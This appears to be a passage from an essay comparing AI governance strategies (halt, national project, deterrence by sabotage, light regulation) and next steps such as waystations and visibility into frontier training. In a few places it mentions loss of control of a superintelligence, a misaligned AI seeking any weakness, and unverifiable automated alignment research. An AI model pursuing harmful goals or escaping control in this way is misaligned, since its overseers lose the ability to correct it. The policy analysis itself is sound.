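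Rivals could make the standoff more stable by cooperating. They could allow more monitoring, as countries did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let them fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some data centres, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But the more they did this, the more the arrangement would resemble an Off Switch, and the less it would avoid the difficulties of negotiation. The MIRI agreement's protective actions also come close to sabotage, so the agreement differs from the standoff less in its final threat than in how much the parties agree on beforehand.

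Deterrence has no natural end, so it lasts until the two sides replace it with an agreement or one of them finds a way to hide its projects. While it lasts, companies could still build an uncontrollable superintelligence for profit if states attack only projects that aim at dominance.

### Light regulation and better defences

The last proposal, defensive acceleration, is the closest to present policy. Companies remain in charge of AI development under fairly light rules, while governments and developers invest in protective technologies, such as secure software and systems that detect new diseases. Barnett and Scher trace the strategy to a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Parikh calls a similar plan "immunization" because it tries to make society resistant to harm from AI instead of preventing advanced AI.

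Its advocates can point to several advantages. People would get the benefits of AI sooner. China would have less reason to feel threatened than by a military project, and power might stay divided among many developers. Companies and governments can also start without waiting for an agreement. Some measures are cheap, such as monitoring orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily obtain the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

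*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hands-off camp that wants even less control. This camp opposes any restrictions on AI developers, models or chips, and would sell chips to adversaries. It argues that export controls would concentrate power and could lead to a world government. Supporters of defensive acceleration may share the fear of concentrated power, but they don't assume that AI will be harmless if governments leave it alone.

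The plan requires a working defence against every catastrophic use of AI before attackers are ready. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons make this very unlikely, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that spreads, while a defender has to protect billions of people. Deterrence doesn't help much, since attackers who are willing to die may not care about retaliation. Scher and colleagues add that a defence that would work in the long run can still arrive too late. Engineers may eventually be able to secure all critical software, but AI that can attack it will probably exist before they finish.

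A defence that usually works may still fall short of existential security. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that an attack got through and caused an existential catastrophe, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

Defenders of the plan could fairly answer that most failures wouldn't end civilisation. A pandemic might kill millions of people, but the survivors could improve their defences. That answer works better for terrorism than for a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for any remaining weakness and might leave no chance to recover. Tighter control of dangerous materials would also help, but Barnett and Scher note that governments would then have to intervene much more than the word "light" suggests.

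Barnett and Scher say that nobody has satisfactorily explained how the present course of light regulation could continue without a major risk of extinction. They can imagine three endings: one country or company gains a decisive advantage, the defences hold, or governments agree to control AI together. Only the second is part of the plan for light regulation. They also expect governments to take more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces, so light regulation may be temporary.

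### Published ratings

Barnett and Scher rate how much of each main danger the four scenarios involve:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means a lasting bad order, such as a global dictatorship. The halt has the best ratings, but they cover only how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about. They don't include the chance of achieving it, which is the halt's main difficulty.

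*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes nine visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. It gives each vision four separate colour ratings, for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. Green means high feasibility or low risk, red means the opposite, and yellow is in between. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of a course on AI policy, the nine visions differ in whether companies or governments are in control and in whether development is centralised or spread out.

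Delaney and colleagues call these ratings subjective. They trace much of the disagreement between the visions to factual questions that nobody can yet answer, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power. The colour used to rate a vision's feasibility also doesn't show who would have to achieve it or by when.

Barnett and Scher name a 2024 analysis by Martin and colleagues as some of the work closest to theirs. It compares a national project and a global moratorium with "cooperative development", in which national and international rules help responsible developers stay ahead and use their AI to defend against dangerous AI. This is similar to defensive acceleration but with more regulation. Martin and colleagues find that the best strategy depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI can do any remote worker's job:

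| Alignment | Such AI arrives within about five years | It takes more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | National project | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | National project or moratorium | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If such AI were only a year or two away, they think a moratorium might be necessary even if alignment were easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

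The table shows only the effect of these two factors. It assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts with no preference among them. Martin and colleagues separately judge cooperative development the most feasible and a moratorium the least. By feasibility they mean whether people who work on AI governance could persuade the relevant governments and companies. A moratorium could therefore rank last on their measure and still be quite likely to succeed if both governments tried. They made this judgement two years before AI became an issue in the 2026 American elections.

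All of these ratings are judgements, because there are no past superintelligence projects from which to calculate failure rates. The raters' preferences tend to follow from the same assumptions as their ratings. Barnett and Scher expect alignment to be very hard, prefer a halt, and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". Someone who expected alignment to be easy would give the national project a lower risk of loss of control and might prefer it. Martin and colleagues treat cooperative development as the default, partly because it is the easiest strategy to abandon for another. Hendrycks and colleagues favour their own mixture of deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness. Delaney and colleagues aim to map the options rather than choose one.

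The table below applies the same five questions to each proposal. Its entries are judgements too.

| | Halt | National project | Threat of sabotage | Light regulation and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which steps does it require?** | Agree on limits, find the chips, verify compliance, restrain outsiders | Keep the lead, avoid war, control a superintelligence, turn it into dominance | Watch rivals' projects, keep the means to disrupt them, make red lines clear | Build and spread a defence against every catastrophic threat before attackers are ready |
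| **Who is able to take them?** | The US and China together, after building capacity to inspect | The US can start alone, but nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence | Each major power can start alone | Companies and governments can start now, but nobody knows how to block every threat |
| **Which step is weakest?** | Getting both governments to agree | Controlling the superintelligence | Keeping projects visible and vulnerable | Defending against biological weapons and uncontrolled AI |
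| **Would it last?** | Probably for some years; decades are doubtful | Perhaps indefinitely, even if it became a tyranny | Only while sabotage is faster than breakout | Doubtful, because one serious gap could be enough |
| **How does it end?** | Cautious development resumes once researchers can show that it is safe | The US sets the rules, with no settled plan for what follows | In an agreement, or when one side breaks out | The defences hold, one side wins, or governments agree on controls |

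## Choosing next steps when the end-state is uncertain

Each of the main end-states depends on a step that may never become feasible, and nobody knows yet which can be reached. Governments, companies and campaigners still have to decide what to do in 2027. They could take steps that help with many end-states, build the ability to regulate while holding back on rules, aim for a milestone that would make the rest easier, or pursue several routes at once.

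### Steps that help with many end-states

Delaney and colleagues compared policy objectives across their nine strategic visions and found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of them. A larger American lead over China is desirable in fewer, because some visions try to preserve a balance of power between countries. Better cybersecurity also complicates deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals can still sabotage each other's projects.

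The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did something similar for Europe in *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators judged more than forty policies on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in five scenarios, and kept twenty that did well in all five. The scenarios are that AI progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the US and China race, an incident leads to international cooperation, or AI automates its own development. The twenty policies include hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, funding safety research, and developing tools to verify international agreements. CFG rates the verification tools as essential if the US and China race or cooperate. They are less urgent if progress levels off, but would be ready if it sped up again.

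This is a form of scenario planning, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. But an end-state, unlike a scenario, is something people try to bring about, so a policy can do well in every scenario and still be bad for a particular end-state. For example, CFG wants special zones where companies can build data centres quickly, because Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI compute. The zones might strengthen Europe in all five scenarios, but they would also give inspectors more sites to watch during a halt and give more European businesses a reason to oppose one.

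CFG also warns governments not to pick and choose from the list, because the options depend on one another. For example, its proposed "CERN for AI", a jointly run research institution, would need compute from the special zones. If CFG is right, the list is less robust than it looks, because even an option that works in every scenario would depend on governments adopting several others, and CFG gives some of the options, such as unifying Europe's capital markets, a low rating for political tractability.

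An earlier attempt to find good next steps became outdated almost immediately. Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in October and November 2022 and got 107 responses. It asked respondents about their theories of victory and about funding for 53 "intermediate goals", meaning goals more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. One of the survey's researchers later said that this and other events had changed the field so much that the survey had some odd omissions.

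It is also hard to tell which goals are robust. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. And the steps that everybody can support may be too weak to achieve anything. Suppose there are four equally likely futures, with a different end-state reachable in each. A robust step adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success in all four. Training treaty negotiators adds 12 points in the future where only a halt can work and nothing in the others. That is an average of 3 points, so the specialised step is better.

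Defenders of robust steps can reply that nobody knows these numbers, and that specialised steps often do harm in futures they weren't designed for. If preparing for a treaty reduced the chance of success by 4 points in the future where only a national project can work, its average gain would also fall to 2 points. Robust steps are also easier to pass, because people who disagree about the end-state can vote for them for different reasons.

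Choosing easy steps has that political advantage, but it can delay harder steps that are necessary. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks areas of AI safety and security research by multiplying importance by tractability, each scored out of five. An area that scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability gets 5 points, while one that scores 3 for both gets 9. Capability forecasting came first, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts rated eight other areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. This ranking is a sensible way to choose the next grant, but if a harder area is a necessary step, somebody eventually has to work on it, and starting late could make it infeasible.

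### Building capacity and holding back on rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that people will develop *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
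2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and limit the risks.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

One argument for waiting is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It was built on an earlier model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

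Winter and Bullock would therefore begin by requiring companies to disclose information. Under *transparency requirements*, companies would publish their safety policies, and under *reporting requirements*, they would tell the government in confidence what they can't safely publish. Winter and Bullock also want protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, better security at AI companies, and officials who understand the technology. BlueDot points out that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think of AI as a "normal technology", support a similar policy despite a very different forecast. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should still support the plan, because they saw "no realistic chance" of a treaty banning frontier development becoming law soon.

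Libertarians object that officials who have the means to regulate will want to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that this could happen but replies that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with a competent regulator than an unprepared one.

The opposite worry, that nobody will use the capacity in time, is more serious for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Suppose that clear evidence of danger will appear in three years, but that governments can monitor AI development for only four years. Suppose also that training enough staff takes three years and passing a law takes two.

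- If the government waits for the evidence and then does both at once, it can act after six years.
- If it has already trained the staff but has no law, it can act after five.
- If it has the staff and a law that takes effect when the evidence appears, it can act after three.

Only the last option meets the deadline. In this example, capacity without a legal power to act saves a year, but the government is still too late. Congress is also slow. Winter and Bullock note that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

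Winter and Bullock mention a possible remedy called an *if-then commitment*, a rule that applies only once a specified trigger occurs. Legislators could pass one now without slowing anybody down today. It is hard to choose a trigger that won't go out of date like the one in SB 1047, so it would be better for an agency to define the trigger and keep it up to date. But Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them. Their plan is therefore narrower than Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, which includes the authority to stop development. A government that followed Winter and Bullock's plan might see a catastrophe coming and have no legal way to prevent it.

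Waiting can also close options that nobody decided to close. Developers can publish a model that nobody can recall, and chips can spread to places that nobody monitors. Winter and Bullock's strategy works best for rules that legislators can add later with little extra difficulty, and works badly for anything that has to be in place before a particular model exists.

### Aiming for a waystation

Carlsmith suggests planning around *waystations*, intermediate milestones that can serve as the main goals for now. Examples include a global pause, a powerful coalition of countries that take safety seriously, and AI that does much of the alignment research. Carlsmith also lists a standoff enforced by threats of sabotage, although Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a lasting strategy.

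Carlsmith thinks it should be clear why the path becomes much easier after a good waystation. A global pause seems to meet this standard, because researchers would have more time and nobody would be racing them. But the time helps only if people can finish something useful before the pause breaks down. According to Carlsmith, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a pause followed by "enhanced human labor". This means people with much greater abilities, perhaps gained through biology or *whole brain emulation*, in which a computer reproduces the workings of a human brain. Such people would start with human motives, so they might be easier to trust than an AI. But Carlsmith says brain emulation could take a long time, and a pause might not last that long.

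Automated alignment research is a waystation at which AI could do the work of thousands of good alignment researchers. This would make the next steps easier only if developers could check the research and were willing to put enough of the AI's labour into safety. If they couldn't check it, a company might trust a method that fails on a more powerful system. The same AI could probably also speed up ordinary AI research, so a company under pressure might use it mainly for that and reach dangerous systems sooner.

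To compare waystations, we can multiply two numbers:

gain = (increase in the chance of reaching it) × (how much reaching it increases the chance of success).

A milestone that would help less can be the better target if people can do more to bring it about. Suppose campaigning raises the chance of a pause from 5 to 8 percent, and a pause would raise the chance of eventual success from 30 to 60 percent. Campaigning then raises the chance of success by 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9 percentage points. Suppose also that extra work raises the chance of reliable automated alignment research from 40 to 50 percent, and that this research would raise the chance of success from 30 to 45 percent. The extra work then raises the chance of success by 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 points.

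The second number is easy to overestimate because governments that manage to agree on a pause are probably more competent than most, and might have done well without one. If 20 of the pause's 30 points came from having better governments, the gain from campaigning for it would fall to 0.3 points.

Carlsmith accepts the objection that a waystation only postpones the problem, since somebody still has to find a way from there to the end. But people at the waystation would know more than we do now, so it makes little sense to demand a complete route in advance. Choosing a waystation does require a good reason to expect the rest to be easier from there, and "we will have more time" is an incomplete reason without an account of how people will use that time.

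### Pursuing several routes at once

A *depth-first* plan follows one route in detail and fails if any of its necessary conditions is false. A *breadth-first* plan has several routes that depend on different conditions. For example, governments might try to negotiate a halt while researchers work on aligning more powerful AI in case the talks fail, and engineers improve defences in case alignment fails too. Google's safety plan from April 2025 has a little of this breadth, since it includes ways to keep a model from pursuing harmful goals and to limit the damage if it pursues them anyway.

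A backup matters only when the main plan has failed, so we should estimate its chances on that assumption. Suppose a halt has a 20 percent chance. If the halt fails, alignment in time has a 30 percent chance, and if both fail, defences have a 10 percent chance of being enough. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.50.

The estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds must assume that there is no halt and that companies are probably still racing. An estimate based on a long, calm pause would assume the halt that had failed to happen. Additional routes also raise the overall chance of success less than they seem to if they need the same political will.

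Spreading effort over several routes can leave all of them too weak. CFG argues for concentrating compute and talent in its CERN for AI on these grounds, saying that small, scattered research efforts have repeatedly failed to achieve much. Routes can also interfere with each other. If the US builds a national project as a backup for a halt, China may take it as proof that the US never wanted a halt.

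The first problem is manageable because organisations can specialise and the routes don't need equal funding. The second is harder, which is a reason to choose backups that don't undermine the main plan, such as better defences against biological weapons, and to be open about what would trigger the other backups. Barnett and Scher show that several routes can be considered without pursuing them all, since they examined four and recommend one.

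### Small corrections without a fixed end

All four approaches require people to think about distant outcomes. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials rarely do this and mostly shouldn't. They can't rank every value or foresee every consequence, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one, and correct it when it goes wrong. This view is called *incrementalism*. Two people with opposite goals can agree on a small change, and a small mistake is usually easy to fix.

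Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that incrementalism is suitable when present policies are mostly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. AI policy does not clearly meet either condition. Incrementalism also relies on surviving mistakes and learning from them, which may be impossible if the mistake is losing control of a superintelligence.

Incrementalists can answer that long-range planners don't know the future either, and that small steps can follow each other quickly. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes governments' choice between acting on little evidence and waiting for conclusive evidence that may come too late. It discusses a guide that advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and preserve the ability to adapt. That is good advice for accidents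 society can recover from, but for other accidents, small corrections have to begin before the first failure. Officials therefore need a way to detect problems before a model leaves the company's control.

### Seeing inside frontier training

Government visibility into frontier training means that, while a company is still developing a model, officials know how much compute the company is using, what its safety tests have found, how well it protects the weights, and how much of its research is done by AI. American officials now depend mostly on companies' cooperation for this information.

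President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages companies to give the government access to models before release, but rules out mandatory licensing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency will run classified tests. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Federal agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the main ones). A White House group has since called incident reporting a duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*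 mentions no penalty for companies that don't report.

Access shortly before release also comes too late for some dangers. A company could use a model for months to build its successor before offering the first model to customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

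| Approach | What its supporters might do about visibility | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help many end-states | Require confidential reports on large training runs | Officials need the information for a halt, a national project or ordinary regulation |
| Build capacity | Restore federal reporting and hire people who can understand the reports | Officials learn to use the information before they need it |
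| Aim for a waystation | Work towards detecting every training run above a set size | Negotiating a halt is easier if one country can already monitor itself |
| Pursue several routes | Combine company reports with whistleblowers, outside evaluators and records of chip sales | A company can hide a run from one source more easily than from all of them |
| Make small corrections | Add one duty at a time and revise it after each incident | Officials can't correct what they can't see |

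As a first step, all five could support mandatory, confidential reports to a federal office whose staff can check them. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have done part of this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock say that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and that the companies didn't object to the basic idea. Officials abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

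Congress could try again. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could win enough votes to override a veto. From January 2027, committees can also subpoena documents without the president's signature, and Lau and colleagues report that the new majorities seem eager to use their power. In the meantime, states can improve their own rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements SB 53 will matter for AI governance elsewhere.

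Supporters of the five approaches would disagree about what comes next. Someone aiming for a halt would want reports in a form that foreign inspectors could eventually verify, even if this cost more now. Winter and Bullock would add audits but wouldn't limit training until the danger was clearer. An incrementalist would wait to see what was in the first reports.

Visibility could do harm if the desired end-state is light regulation with strong defences, which depends partly on power staying divided among many developers. A president who knew which company was closest to a breakthrough could more easily take control of that company, and light regulation could turn into a national project. Winter and Bullock think it quite unlikely that a government's skill at evaluating models would lead to bad outcomes. But the risk depends on who receives the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports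 that staff at the federal centre for testing AI, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June that the Federal Trade Commission is no longer politically independent, which makes it harder to keep the work outside a president's control.

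Congress could reduce this danger by requiring that members of both parties on the relevant committees receive the same reports, and by restricting how the executive branch may use them. More recipients would make a leak more likely, so the most sensitive details, such as new algorithms, should stay with the company, where cleared inspectors could examine them without taking copies.
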